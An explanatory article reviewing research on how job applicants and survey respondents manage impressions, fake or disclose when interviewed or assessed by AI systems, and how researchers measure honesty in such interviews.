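# Impression management toward AI interviewers

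## What is impression management, and what is an AI interviewer?

Impression management is anything a person does to influence how others see them. People do it in most social situations, but researchers have studied it especially closely in job interviews, where applicants have little time and a strong reason to make a good impression. For most of the history of that research, the interviewers were human. Employers now also use AI systems to ask the questions, score the answers, or both, and similar systems ask people personal questions in surveys. Psychologists and economists have begun to test whether people present themselves more or less honestly to these systems than to a person.

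Suppose an interviewer asks an applicant for a customer-service job to describe a time she dealt with an angry customer. She once worked on the front desk of a hotel, and one evening a guest shouted at her because the hotel had given away his room. She might simply say that he shouted, she apologised, and she found him another room. She might tell the same story more favourably, emphasising that she kept her voice down and adding, truthfully, that the guest thanked her the next morning. Or she might decide that the true story isn't impressive enough and invent a drunken guest, a threat to call the police, and a manager who later praised her as an example to the rest of the staff.

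The grateful guest is an example of *honest impression management*, which means presenting true strengths to advantage. The drunken guest is an example of *deceptive impression management*, which means exaggerating, inventing or hiding facts to look better. Researchers on job interviews usually call this faking. *Impression Management and Faking in Job Interviews* (Bourdage, Roulin and Levashina, 2017) describes tactics that can take either form. An applicant can talk up her abilities (self-promotion), flatter the interviewer (ingratiation) or make excuses for a bad episode (defensive tactics). Praise for the company, for example, is honest if she admires the company. The words can be identical in both forms, so it is not surprising that observers are poor at telling them apart.

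The difference matters for *validity*, the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure or predicts later performance. Nearly everyone dresses up for an interview, and interviewers know it, so it doesn't change how candidates rank. Exaggeration can change the ranking because some applicants do a great deal of it and others hardly any, and the interviewer can't tell how much to discount.

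Socially desirable responding and faking are related to these terms but distinct from them. *Socially desirable responding* is giving the answer that looks good instead of the accurate one, as when a survey respondent who drinks every night reports two glasses a week. Applicants who fake often have a narrower aim. *A Model of Faking Likelihood in the Employment Interview* (Levashina and Campion, 2006) argues that applicants distort their answers to fit what the job seems to require, which may differ from what society approves of. In the paper's example, most people would look better answering no to "Can you handle seeing someone suffer?", but an applicant for a nursing job would look better answering yes.

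*Self-disclosure* is telling an interviewer personal information, especially what is sensitive or unflattering. Self-disclosure and faking can vary separately. The hotel applicant could admit that she lost her last job and still invent the drunken guest, or she could say nothing private and tell no lies. A system that elicits more self-disclosure therefore does not necessarily reduce fabrication.

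Interview researchers use "impression management" in the broad sense given above, but personality researchers often reserve it for deliberate distortion. They contrast it with self-deception, in which a person gives a flattering answer and believes it, as when an applicant sincerely overrates her own patience.

### When applicants fake

Levashina and Campion's model makes faking depend on three things, and multiplies them:

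Faking = f(capacity × willingness × opportunity)

*Capacity* to fake well comes from fluent speech, social skill, cognitive ability, and some knowledge of the job and of what the questions are meant to assess. *Willingness* depends on personality and integrity, and on circumstances such as whether applicants think they are unlikely to be caught or feel that earlier interviewers were unfair. *Opportunity* depends on the interview itself. Applicants have plenty of room to fake in a short, loose conversation with one interviewer who has not seen their records, or when they answer hypothetical questions, because nobody can check the answers.

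The model multiplies the three factors, so an applicant will not fake if any one of them is zero. For example, a gifted storyteller with no wish to lie will not fake, however lax the interview. The components within each factor are added together, so removing one, such as by replacing hypothetical questions with questions about past jobs, reduces the opportunity to fake but does not eliminate it. The model covers attempts to fake, whether or not they succeed. An applicant who sees no safe way to fake may turn to honest impression management instead, so a fall in lying does not necessarily mean that she has stopped trying to manage the impression she makes.

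This was a theory with 19 propositions, drawn largely from research on personality tests and on lying, and at least one of them did poorly when tested. Levashina and Campion expected follow-up questions to discourage faking, since a liar who has to elaborate may slip. They tested this a year later in an experiment reported in Levashina and Campion, *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*. Human interviewers asked each of 151 students 14 questions in practice interviews, and either probed after each answer ("Could you please elaborate?") or kept to the script. On an anonymous questionnaire with a five-point scale, students who were probed reported more faking, averaging 1.91 against 1.52 for the others. In informal talks afterwards, they explained that they had taken the probes as hints about which answers mattered. The probes were standard prompts rather than pointed challenges, and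 the students had a grade at stake instead of a job, but the result bears directly on AI systems that ask follow-up questions.

How much impression management goes on when people interview people? Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, carried out a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Their base rates for interviews come from 17 samples with 2,097 people in all:

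| Tactics | Average frequency in interviews | Average frequency at work |
|---|---|---|
| Self-focused, such as self-promotion | 4.30 | 4.38 |
| Other-focused, such as ingratiation | 4.66 | 2.68 |
| All tactics | 4.42 | 3.80 |

These are mean ratings, not percentages, and the article names no common response scale, so they can only be compared with one another. The gap between the two kinds of tactic in interviews is smaller than the spread among the averages of the pooled samples, so it supports only weak conclusions. The drop in ingratiation once people have the job is far larger, though it is based on two samples. Both kinds of tactic correlated with better interview ratings, at 0.24 for self-focused tactics and 0.17 for other-focused tactics, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

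Peck and Levashina's figures mix honest tactics with deceptive ones. Levashina and Campion measured faking alone, by asking 85 students about a real job interview within a day of it. About 86% said they had embellished, 75% had invented something and 34% had presented other people's experiences or accomplishments as their own. These percentages probably make the faking sound worse than it was, because any answer above "to no extent" counted, and the average for inventing was only 1.81 out of 5. Still, candidates do fake with human interviewers, and any claim about lying to AI interviewers has to be compared with that baseline.

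Levashina and Campion state that they left the interviewer's own characteristics and behaviour out of the model. Eleven years later, Bourdage and colleagues still called research on the target of impression management very sparse. Replacing a human interviewer with software changes the part of the situation that researchers had studied least.

### What the AI does in an AI interview

An interview involves at least four jobs: asking the questions, reacting to the answers, scoring them, and deciding who goes through. An AI can do any of these. An *AI interviewer* does the first two, asking a person questions by text, voice or video and responding to the answers. An *AI assessor* scores the answers, whether a person or an AI asked the questions. The same product may do both.

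An AI can conduct a job interview without making the hiring decision. Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* describes an experiment in which the economist Brian Jabarian and a coauthor worked with a recruiting firm to randomly assign 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an AI agent or a human recruiter. The agent asked the questions and followed up, and the applicants knew it was an AI. Human recruiters then read the transcripts, listened to the audio and made every hiring decision, so applicants interviewed by the AI still had to impress people.

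The reverse arrangement is also common. In a *one-way video interview*, also called an asynchronous video interview, the applicant records answers to preset questions with no interviewer present. If software then scores the recording, it is an AI assessor but not an AI interviewer, because it didn't respond to the applicant as she spoke. Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026), in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, point out that applicants in this format have to perform without real-time feedback or adjustment by either side.

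Other formats give the applicant something to interact with. A text chat sends written questions and may respond to each answer or move to the next question on a list. A voice agent holds a spoken conversation. Some employers add an animated character with a face, and Burleigh (2026) reports in Fortune that both virtual avatars and chatbots are now used in interview rounds. These formats differ in how much they feel like being with another person. Because impression management is a habit aimed at other people, that difference could matter as much as the underlying technology.

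Some evidence from interviews between humans suggests that it matters whether the interviewer also does the scoring. Peck and Levashina found that impression management was correlated with higher ratings when the interviewer rated the applicant (0.27), but less so when a separate observer did (0.11, not statistically significant). They argue that an interviewer who is busy asking and listening has little attention left for distinguishing charm from substance. The margins of error overlap, so the difference is suggestive at best, but it is a reason not to assume that an experiment that changes only the judge shows what happens when the interviewer changes too.

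By late 2026 these interviews are common. Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, surveyed 2,832 active job seekers in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Germany and Australia, and 48% had taken an AI-led interview in the past year, according to Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026). That figure covers live AI conversations, written or chat questions and AI-scored recordings, so it includes AI assessors as well as AI interviewers. Greenhouse also surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the same countries, and 52% said they already use structured AI interviews, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). Greenhouse benefits if the practice looks normal. It also advises employers to have a recruiter review the AI's scores before any candidate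 advances or is rejected, which would leave the decision to a human.

### Two opposed predictions

One prediction is that the hotel applicant will stop managing impressions when her interviewer is an AI. Much impression management comes from *social image concern*, which is caring what another person thinks of you even when nothing else depends on it. Peck and Levashina describe impression management as a social process between an actor, a target and their surroundings, and an AI interviewer removes the human target. If this prediction is right, the applicant will tell the small true story, and the nightly drinker will give the survey his real number.

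The other prediction is that she lies more freely. Inventing a drunken guest to somebody's face is uncomfortable, and part of what restrains her is the thought of that person catching on. Software doesn't look suspicious when she lies. Levashina and Campion proposed that applicants become more willing to fake when they think the interviewer is naive or can't check their answers, and many people may think that of a machine. Resentment could also make her more willing to lie, since Levashina and Campion suggested that people who feel unfairly treated see less wrong in faking.

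Both predictions start from the absence of a person, so argument alone can't settle which is right. Concern for their social image gives people a motive to look better than they are, but also a motive not to look like liars. An AI interviewer may weaken both motives, and which effect is larger could depend on what is at stake. The drinker in the survey gains only a better appearance from a false answer, so he has little reason to give one when no person is there to judge him. The job applicant still has a reason to look better than he is, because he wants the job whether the interviewer is a person or a machine.

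Each prediction also depends on a belief about the system that applicants may not hold. The hope that they will be candid assumes they feel unobserved, but they may well expect a recruiter to read the transcript later. The fear that they will lie assumes they think the system is easy to fool. If they instead think it is checking their dates of employment as they talk, they will see a higher chance of getting caught and, by Levashina and Campion's reasoning, should fake less.

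Some applicants do try to fool software. *Human Resources Director* reports that 62% of the American job seekers in Greenhouse's October survey had tried at least one tactic to get past automated screening. Of those, 40%, or about a quarter of all the American respondents, had added skills or keywords that they do not have. But the AI was screening written applications, not conducting interviews, and people padded their CVs long before software read them.

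Sakib and colleagues cite earlier research in which automated evaluation of one-way interviews tended to reduce deception. But in their own study of about 18,000 Reddit entries and interviews with 17 people, they found applicants using workarounds and deceptive practices, in some cases because they thought the process was unfair. The two findings may not conflict. Some of the earlier research compares one-way interviews with live ones, which changes the format as well as the evaluator, and the study of Reddit users and interviewees had no comparison group who had faced a human.

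## How do researchers measure honesty in an interview?

Studies of AI and honesty can reach different conclusions because they measure honesty in different ways. When the hotel applicant tells her story about the drunken guest, the interviewer can't tell whether it happened, and usually the researchers can't either. They have to infer her honesty from indirect evidence, such as what she admits afterwards or how much her answers change with the audience. Depending on the method, an AI can seem to have encouraged lying when it only made people more willing to admit it, or to have encouraged honesty when it only got them to say more.

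### Questionnaires about faking

The most direct method is to ask applicants after the interview which tactics they used. *Essays on faking in the employment interview* describes a questionnaire that sorts faking into four broad kinds and eleven narrower ones. The questionnaire is based partly on popular interview guides and conversations with job candidates.

Later studies often use only a few items. In the experiments in *From Opacity to Transparency*, applicants recorded one-way video interviews after learning whether a human or an AI would evaluate them, so there was no AI interviewer. Afterwards they rated three statements about invention on a seven-point scale, including "I told fictional stories to best present my credentials." In one experiment, 398 people competed for a writing job that paid $50 for two hours' work. Their average rating was 1.51, so most admitted to little or no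 invention. The three items had a reliability of 0.87, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, so people who admitted to one sort of invention tended to admit to the others. This doesn't show that they admitted to everything.

Another experiment in the series measured honest self-promotion separately. This is good practice because some questionnaires, as Bourdage and colleagues note, mix honest and deceptive tactics. On such a questionnaire, an applicant who truthfully mentions the grateful guest could score as high as one who invents a drunken guest.

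Applicants who have just lied to get a job may also lie about it on the questionnaire. If everyone under-reports to the same degree, researchers can still compare an AI assessor with a human one. The comparison fails if the type of assessor affects how frankly applicants answer. Suppose applicants invent stories equally often for both, but feel less ashamed of having tried to fool software. They would then admit to more invented stories after an AI interview, and the AI would appear to have made them less honest.

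*From Opacity to Transparency* reports precautions against this. The researchers told applicants that their questionnaire answers would not affect their pay. Before the interview, they also measured each person's general tendency to give flattering answers, and afterwards they asked how comfortable people were about the confidentiality of their replies. Neither measure differed detectably between the groups. The confidentiality question is the more relevant check because people answered it after they knew who would judge them, but a single question is weak grounds for ruling the problem out.

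### Scales that count improbable virtues

Researchers can also use scales designed to detect people who claim to be better than anyone plausibly is, without asking about the interview. Researchers have used such scales since the early days of personality testing, according to *Impression management in daily life*. The most popular of the older ones, the Marlowe–Crowne Social Desirability Scale, has 33 true-or-false statements. In studies such as *Kill them with kindness*, respondents get a point for each answer that makes them look good, for a total between 0 and 33.

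The psychologist Delroy Paulhus later separated deliberate distortion from sincere self-flattery in his Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding. Twenty of its 40 statements make up the impression management scale, such as "I never take things that do not belong to me". Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7, and researchers reverse the ratings for the half that describe faults. Paulhus recommended giving a point only for a 6 or a 7, so scores run from 0 to 20. A respondent whose ratings are all 5 after reversal is mildly claiming to be faultless, but she scores 0. Many researchers add up the ratings instead, which gives her 100 out of a possible 140.

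The choice of statements also depends on what people in a country consider good behavior. The Swedish version in *Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding* replaces a statement about littering that the researchers considered culturally inappropriate for Sweden.

A high score does not necessarily mean that somebody is lying. Some people do return lost wallets and never call in sick without being ill, and they will score high by telling the truth. *Dishonest responding or true virtue?* calls this possibility "simple but troubling", and a good deal of evidence supports it. Acquaintances tend to describe high scorers as reliable and trustworthy, and direct tests of cheating have also suggested that high scorers are honest. *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring* concludes that these scales often fail to measure faking and partly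 or mostly measure personality.

*Examining a Dutch short form of The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding* (Noteborn, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scale detects distortion by comparing 100 men's reports of their own aggression with reports from people who knew them. If it did, the two accounts should have agreed less among men with high scores on the scale, but it failed to detect any such bias. The men were volunteers with nothing to gain by looking good, so there may have been little distortion to find.

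This criticism matters less for an experiment than for a hiring decision. An employer who rejects high scorers may be rejecting honest people. In an experiment, random assignment should spread the honest people evenly, so a difference between groups must come from something that happened during the study. Even then, the scale measures how people responded after the interview to statements about their virtues, not whether they told the truth during it.

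### Comparing the same people with and without a judge

Researchers can also ask the same question under different conditions and compare the answers. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, did this with written self-descriptions, without a human or AI interviewer. They told some participants that an AI would assess them and others that a human would. They asked a third group to describe how they approach tasks, without mentioning assessment. At least four days later, most of this third group described themselves again, this time for an AI or a human assessor.

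The baseline is how people describe themselves when nobody is assessing them, and the AI assessor moved people further from it than the human assessor did. Goergen and colleagues call this baseline an approximation of "the ground truth", because people can be wrong about themselves. A man who mistakenly believes he is more logical than his colleagues will overrate himself whether or not anybody is assessing him. The design can therefore measure how much an assessor changes a self-description, but not how accurate the description was to begin with.

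Studies of this kind usually report their results as an *effect size d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. In another of Goergen and colleagues' experiments, 513 people imagined applying to a college and rated how analytically they would approach a task. The average was 6.00 out of 7 with an AI assessor and 5.59 with a human one, a difference of 0.41. Ratings within each group had a spread (a standard deviation) of about 0.93, so

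d = 0.41 / 0.93 = 0.44

By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.44 means that a random person from the AI group would give a higher rating than a random person from the human group about 62% of the time. If the assessor made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

In a related design, researchers tell some people to answer interview questions honestly and others to answer as if they were applying for a place. *Tell me sweet little lies* (2018) used this design to study ordinary selection interviews. The interviews predicted academic performance better when people answered as applicants, but predicted contextual performance, such as helping colleagues, better when people answered honestly. So if an AI interviewer made applicants more honest, the interview might become more valid for one purpose and less valid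 for another.

### Changing only what people believe about the interviewer

Human and machine interviewers differ in things such as voice, timing, warmth and competence. If people behave differently with each, it is hard to know which difference was responsible. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues addressed this problem in *It's Only a Computer* by keeping the interviewer the same and changing what people believed about it.

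Researchers recruited 239 people through Craigslist for a health-screening interview with an animated woman on a screen. She asked questions aloud, nodded, and followed up on the answers. Nobody scored the participants. The experimenters told half of them that artificial intelligence ran the character, and the other half that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and would choose its lines. Whichever they were told, the character was automatic for some participants and controlled by a person for others. With all four combinations, the researchers could separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the actual controller.

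People who believed they were talking to a computer scored lower on Paulhus's impression management scale afterwards (56.29 against 59.76 using summed ratings, d = 0.37). Who or what actually controlled the interviewer made no detectable difference, even though the automatic version made more mistakes. This is fairly good evidence that belief alone matters, because everyone saw the same face and heard the same voice.

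Gratch and colleagues excluded participants who didn't believe what they had been told, as well as sessions in which the system failed or the operator learned which story the participant had heard, leaving 145 people. Dropping people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, for instance if sceptics were more common in one of them. In the "human" condition, a stranger listened from another room, which may have felt more like being overheard than being interviewed. One participant complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The experiment also had no face-to-face human interviewer for comparison.

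The article's example of an impression management item is "I never regret my decisions", which Noteborn and colleagues list under self-deception. This may only be a slip in choosing the example. The article also reports an effect size of d = 0.75 for participants' fear of being judged, but the group averages (16.54 and 18.61) and their standard errors imply about 0.4. Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of how much people disclosed.

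### Checking answers against the facts

The best evidence comes from questions whose answers the researchers already know. *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* reports a study that asked recent university graduates about creditable and embarrassing parts of their academic record, then checked the replies against the university's files. The researchers randomly assigned people to a human telephone interviewer, an automated voice system or a web form. The voice system was much simpler than a conversational AI.

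Records also show which graduates dropped out of the interview. If those with poor grades hang up on the machine more often than on the human, the machine will record fewer poor grades even if nobody lies to it. Most comparisons of survey methods have no such data, according to the same study, and many researchers assume that people who admit to more embarrassing things are being more truthful.

An invented example shows where that assumption goes wrong. Suppose that 40 people in a group of 100 have done something embarrassing. Interviewer A hears 20 admissions, B hears 30 and C hears 45. Suppose also that all the admissions to A and B are true. At least five of the admissions to C must be false, because only 40 people have anything to admit.

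| Interviewer | Admissions | True admissions | False admissions | False denials | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C, if all 40 confess | 45 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C, if only 30 of them confess | 45 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 25 |

C's total is the closest to the true figure of 40, so C is the best choice for a researcher who only wants to know how common the behaviour is. But the total doesn't show which individuals told the truth, so C's answers could be the most accurate of the three or the least. They are more accurate than B's only if at least 38 of the 45 admissions are true.

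An interview can record a false admission if someone misunderstands the question or speech-recognition software transcribes a "no" incorrectly. Someone might also exaggerate a problem because a sympathetic system seems to encourage it. These possibilities don't make B better than C in practice, but they mean that the count of admissions can't show which is better. B ranks above A here only on the assumption that nobody confessed falsely to either. An employer or a doctor needs the right answer about each person, which requires something to check each answer against.

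Researchers can check an applicant's grades against university records, but many things that matter in an interview leave no record, such as how calmly an applicant for a hotel job dealt with a guest. Economists sometimes avoid this problem by using paid tasks, such as reporting coin tosses. Comparing the reports with the results expected by chance shows how much a group lied, but not which members did.

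### Judging the story itself

When no record exists, researchers can look for signs in the interview that an applicant made things up. In the writing-job experiment in *From Opacity to Transparency*, every applicant had already written a 200-word piece on green technology. An outside rater read the piece, watched the applicant's interview, and judged how much the applicant seemed to have embellished. The piece was meant to help raters spot exaggeration by giving them a sample of the applicant's real ability.

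The raters saw the most embellishment among applicants who expected an AI to judge them and had no explanation of how it worked. Those applicants also admitted to the most invention, so the two measures agree. However, comparing interview answers with a short essay on renewable energy is an imprecise test, because many people talk better than they write and the essay can't show whether someone really solved a problem at work three years ago. The raters' averages were around 3, about twice the applicants' own 1.51 if both used the same seven-point scale. The applicants may have hidden a lot, or raters who are asked to look for embellishment may tend to find it. Each interview had only one rater, so it is unknown whether another would have agreed.

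The same raters also used *criteria-based content analysis*, a method from criminology and psychology that scores an account for details typical of true memories. They rated 14 features as absent (0), partly present (1) or fully present (2), for a total of 0 to 28. The hotel applicant would gain points for quoting the guest's words, mentioning that the lift was broken that night, correcting herself about the date, or admitting that she had handled the first minute badly. People who make up a story tend to leave out such details because they have no memory to draw on and want the story to sound smooth.

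Lower scores went with more self-reported invention, but the correlation was only −0.13, so the two measures share less than 2% of their variation. *From Opacity to Transparency* treats this as support for the questionnaire, though this support is weak, since a doubtful measure can't do much to confirm another. The content scores also weren't independent of the raters' general impressions, because the same person supplied both.

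The method is also difficult to use in job interviews. Applicants rehearse, and career advisers tell them to put events in a clear order and leave out anything irrelevant. A well-prepared applicant with a true story would lose points for following that advice. One of the two questions in the experiment was also hypothetical ("Suppose you made an error..."), so answers to it would not describe a remembered event. Written interviews lack tone of voice but offer other clues, such as the use of commas, which *Linguistic Cues to Faking in Computer Mediated Employment Interviews* considers.

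Software can also look for signs of dishonesty. The first experiment in *From Opacity to Transparency* used it to measure the speech and facial expressions of 466 applicants and found six recurring patterns. Only one, which combined happy and sad expressions with a narrow range of topics, differed between the groups. It was more common when applicants expected to be judged by an AI that hadn't been explained to them. The researchers interpret it as a sign of mental strain and don't claim to know whether it was deliberate. Those applicants also reported more stress, so the pattern could easily come from nervous people telling the truth.

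### Who asks and who judges

In many of the experiments on applicants, everyone records the same one-way interview, and the only difference is a notice saying who will evaluate it. This design isolates the effect of an AI assessor, but it doesn't test an AI interviewer that responds to answers by asking for more detail.

| Study | Who asked | Who judged | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
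| *From Opacity to Transparency* | Nobody live; preset questions | A human or an AI, according to the notice | The judge |
| Goergen and colleagues | Nobody live; written tasks | A human or an AI, according to the instructions | The judge |
| Gratch and colleagues | An animated interviewer | Nobody | Belief about who controlled the interviewer, and who really did |
| Jabarian's experiment with 70,000 applicants | An AI or a human | Human recruiters | The asker |
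| Li and colleagues | One of two chatbots | Software inferred personality for the employer | The chatbot's manner |

In *Confiding in and Listening to Virtual Agents*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2017) had two text chatbots, one cheerful and one reserved, interview 316 real job applicants, and compared how willing the applicants were to confide in each. No applicant faced a human interviewer, so the study can show whether one chatbot drew out more than the other, but not whether either did better than a person.

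## Do people disclose more to a machine?

Most people in surveys, health screenings and research interviews have no job that depends on their answers, yet they may still shade the truth. Someone who drinks every night, for example, may admit to two glasses a week. If people do this mainly to look good to a human listener, they should be franker with a machine.

People often disclose more to a machine, at least when the truth is embarrassing. But the best evidence comes from computer forms and automated telephone calls, and is older than language models. Researchers who study language-model interviewers have tended to measure how much people say and how comfortable they feel, which is easier than checking whether they answer truthfully, for example about how much they drink. In all of this research the machine asked the questions, and no AI graded the people who answered.

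### What researchers knew before language models

In 1973 John Greist and colleagues published a computer interview for assessing suicide risk. According to a review by Gratch and colleagues, people preferred answering questions about suicidal thoughts on the computer to the usual methods, and answered more honestly. In 1996 Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler pooled the existing studies and found that people disclosed more on computers than by traditional methods, especially about anything illegal, unethical or stigmatised. They attributed this to "an illusion of privacy", in which people felt safe from criticism, as if their answers disappeared into the computer.

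Later meta-analyses disagree about the size of the effect, partly because "traditional methods" can mean either a paper form or a human interviewer. Richman and colleagues (1999) found little overall difference between computer and paper questionnaires, but found that people flattered themselves less on a computer than in a face-to-face interview. Dodou and de Winter (2014) pooled scores on social desirability scales, which count the improbable virtues people claim, and found practically no difference between paper and computer. Gnambs and Kaspar (2015) pooled admissions of sensitive behaviour and found more of them on computers than on paper, particularly for the most sensitive subjects. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the computer replaces and how sensitive the question is. Nobody watches a person fill in a paper form, so switching to a computer can do little to reduce embarrassment.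 An AI interviewer usually replaces a person, so it should increase disclosure more.

Gratch and colleagues describe a survey method in which an interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet, which goes into a sealed envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though the interviewer is still in the room and they know that somebody will eventually open the envelope. The prospect of an immediate reaction seems to inhibit them more than the thought that somebody will know.

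Most of these studies count an extra admission as an honest one, but Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau checked graduates' survey answers against university records. *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* reports that graduates revealed more sensitive information on a web form than to a human interviewer on the telephone, and that the web answers were also more accurate. Results for the automated voice system fell in between.

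The ranking also suggests that a machine may lose part of its advantage when it talks, since the web form had no voice and did best. But people can read a web form at their own speed and have to listen to the questions over the telephone, so the voice may not be the reason.

Whether the graduates found a question sensitive depended partly on their own record. A question about failed courses, for instance, is likely to embarrass only those who failed one. If so, a machine increases disclosure most among people with something to hide, and an average over all respondents understates the effect on them.

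People also hang up on machines more readily. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which 24% of respondents broke off an interview with an automated voice system, compared with 2% with a human interviewer. Those lost interviews could offset some of the extra disclosure expected from using a machine.

### Believing that nobody is listening

A web form differs from a telephone interviewer in many ways. Gratch and colleagues' experiment with an animated interviewer isolates one difference, whether participants believe a person is listening. The interviewer began with small talk ("Where are you from originally?"), moved on to symptoms ("How easy is it for you to get a good night's sleep?") and ended with something pleasant, such as what the participant was most proud of. The experimenters promised everyone anonymity, including participants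 they told that a colleague was listening in another room.

Participants who believed a computer was in charge scored lower on impression management and on fear of being judged, but not detectably lower on self-deception. Gratch and colleagues expected this, since privacy affects what people will say to others but has no obvious effect on what they believe about themselves. However, the result for impression management only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), so it needs support from other studies.

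Some participants offered their own explanation. One who thought the interviewer was automated said they had shared a lot of personal things because "a human being would be judgmental."

When the university publicised the research, USC Today reported that people were "more honest about their symptoms" if they believed no human was observing the conversation. This may well be true, but the experiment didn't check participants' answers against their actual symptoms.

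The benefit may also wear off. Gratch and colleagues measured people only once, right after a first conversation. They mention another study in which answers became more socially desirable over time among people who talked repeatedly to a virtual character, and less socially desirable among people who used a text-based system. Perhaps a character with a face starts to feel like an acquaintance whose opinion matters.

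### Do people say more to a language model?

A web form or a recorded voice asks everybody the same questions. A language model can respond to an answer and ask for more, as a human interviewer would, and people might open up for that reason. In *Can AI interview?*, a Copenhagen team (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with an AI or with a human interviewer who had some training but was not an expert. The students knew which they had. Both kinds of interviewer used the same guide, which asked about a time the student needed help with their studies and got it, and a time they needed help and didn't ask.

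| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Average length of an answer, in characters | 112 | 150 |
| Total text from the student, in characters | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Median length of interview, in minutes | 28.9 | 28.3 |
| Concrete detail in the answers, rated 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The students wrote about 65% more to the AI because it asked more than twice as many questions in roughly the same time. The AI took about 3 seconds to produce a question, while the human interviewers took 39 seconds to read an answer and type the next question. Individual answers to the AI were shorter, but that difference could be due to chance. In seven of the 20 AI interviews, the software asked all 44 questions the guide allowed, so the amount of text depends partly on a limit the researchers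 chose. A student who answers 31 questions instead of 14 will usually write more, even if she doesn't trust the interviewer more.

The ratings for concrete detail were close, but the study was too small to show that they were equal. The ratings for human interviewers could have been up to 0.7 of a point higher, or nearly 0.4 lower. Guven and colleagues did not measure whether participants told the truth.

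The skipped questions are more interesting for disclosure than the extra text. Both groups had a skip button, but only five students used it, 22 times in total, and all five were talking to the AI. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, that the students may have treated the AI interview like an ordinary survey, or that they may have grown tired of repetitive follow-up questions. Five people are too few to tell which explanation is right. But if refusing a machine does feel less rude, the same lack of embarrassment that lets the drinker admit how much he really drinks also lets him decline to answer. A skipped question is better for the researcher than a false answer, but it still leaves a gap in the data, and such gaps are probably not random.

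An earlier and even smaller study, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite for answer length. Students on a survey course talked about politics with either an AI or a fellow student, and their answers averaged 52 words with the AI and 33 with a human. The two sets of answers are hard to compare, because the human interviews were spoken, while voice recording kept failing in the AI interviews and most people typed at least some of their answers. Raters again gave the answers to human interviewers slightly higher marks for detail, 3.6 against 3.1, but with only 11 interviews in all, this is very weak evidence of a difference.

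How long people talk also depends on which model conducts the interview. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) used an AI to interview 571 people in Germany about migration policy. Shortly before the study, they tried a newer model, but it asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so they went back to the older one. The newer model might have produced much more text without making people any more candid.

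The largest comparison has a different weakness, which is that it compares research participants with media guests. *MimiTalk* (Liu and Yu, 2025) describes a system in which one language model interviews a person while another supervises the conversation. Liu and Yu compared 121 of the system's interviews with 1,271 from a collection of media transcripts. Media guests have a different purpose from research participants, and usually a different kind of audience. The people MimiTalk interviewed spoke in sentences about 31% longer and used a slightly more varied vocabulary. But when Liu and Yu statistically matched the interviews on length and topic, the vocabulary result reversed, and the people talking to the AI used less varied language than those talking to a human. Neither result measures candour, since a person can speak in long, varied sentences and still withhold a great deal.

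### Do people feel more comfortable?

People often say that an AI interviewer is easier to talk to. In another of Liu and Yu's studies, 20 people tried MimiTalk and consistently described less anxiety than in traditional interviews, mainly because nobody was there to judge them. But most of them knew interviews from looking for work, so they were comparing a conversation where they had nothing to lose with one where they had wanted a job. That difference alone could explain why they felt calmer.

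Leybzon and colleagues asked about sensitive subjects more directly. Their software telephoned 104 members of an American survey panel, introduced itself as an AI, and asked about subjects including personal finances, crime and violence. It made two rounds of calls, in March and April 2025. In April, 70 people picked up, 29 of them hung up during the introduction, and 30 of the remaining 41 finished the survey. Human interviewers later called back the people who had answered at least one question, and 24 took part. Most said they were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive subjects with the AI as with a person, and six said they were more comfortable with the AI. Nobody had said they were more comfortable with the AI after the March round, when the software stuttered and left confusing silences.

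These answers come from people who stayed on the line, and the 29 who hung up at the start may have felt very differently. No group took the same survey with a human for comparison. In the follow-up, a human interviewer asked people whether they would rather talk to a human. Some may have been too polite to say no, so the true preference for the AI may have been stronger than it looks. All the researchers worked for either the company that built the software or the one that runs the panel.

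Leybzon and colleagues also noticed a couple of people giving the same reply to a whole series of questions without listening properly. They suspect that people feel freer to do this when no human is there to hold them accountable, though they could not test the idea. If they are right, an AI interviewer may give people less reason to lie but also less reason to make an effort. A bored respondent who says "somewhat agree" 10 times in a row isn't trying to impress anyone, but his answers may still be inaccurate.

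In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026), 66 people in Brazil talked to a customised version of ChatGPT about their work with software. Afterwards, 91% said they felt comfortable, and 47% said they felt less pressure than in an interview with a human researcher. Nobody in the study had a human interviewer, so participants were comparing the AI with an interview they remembered or imagined. They also showed no clear preference for having the researcher absent. About 44% rated the absence of a human positively and 45% chose the middle of the scale. In answer to another question, 23% said they missed human interaction.

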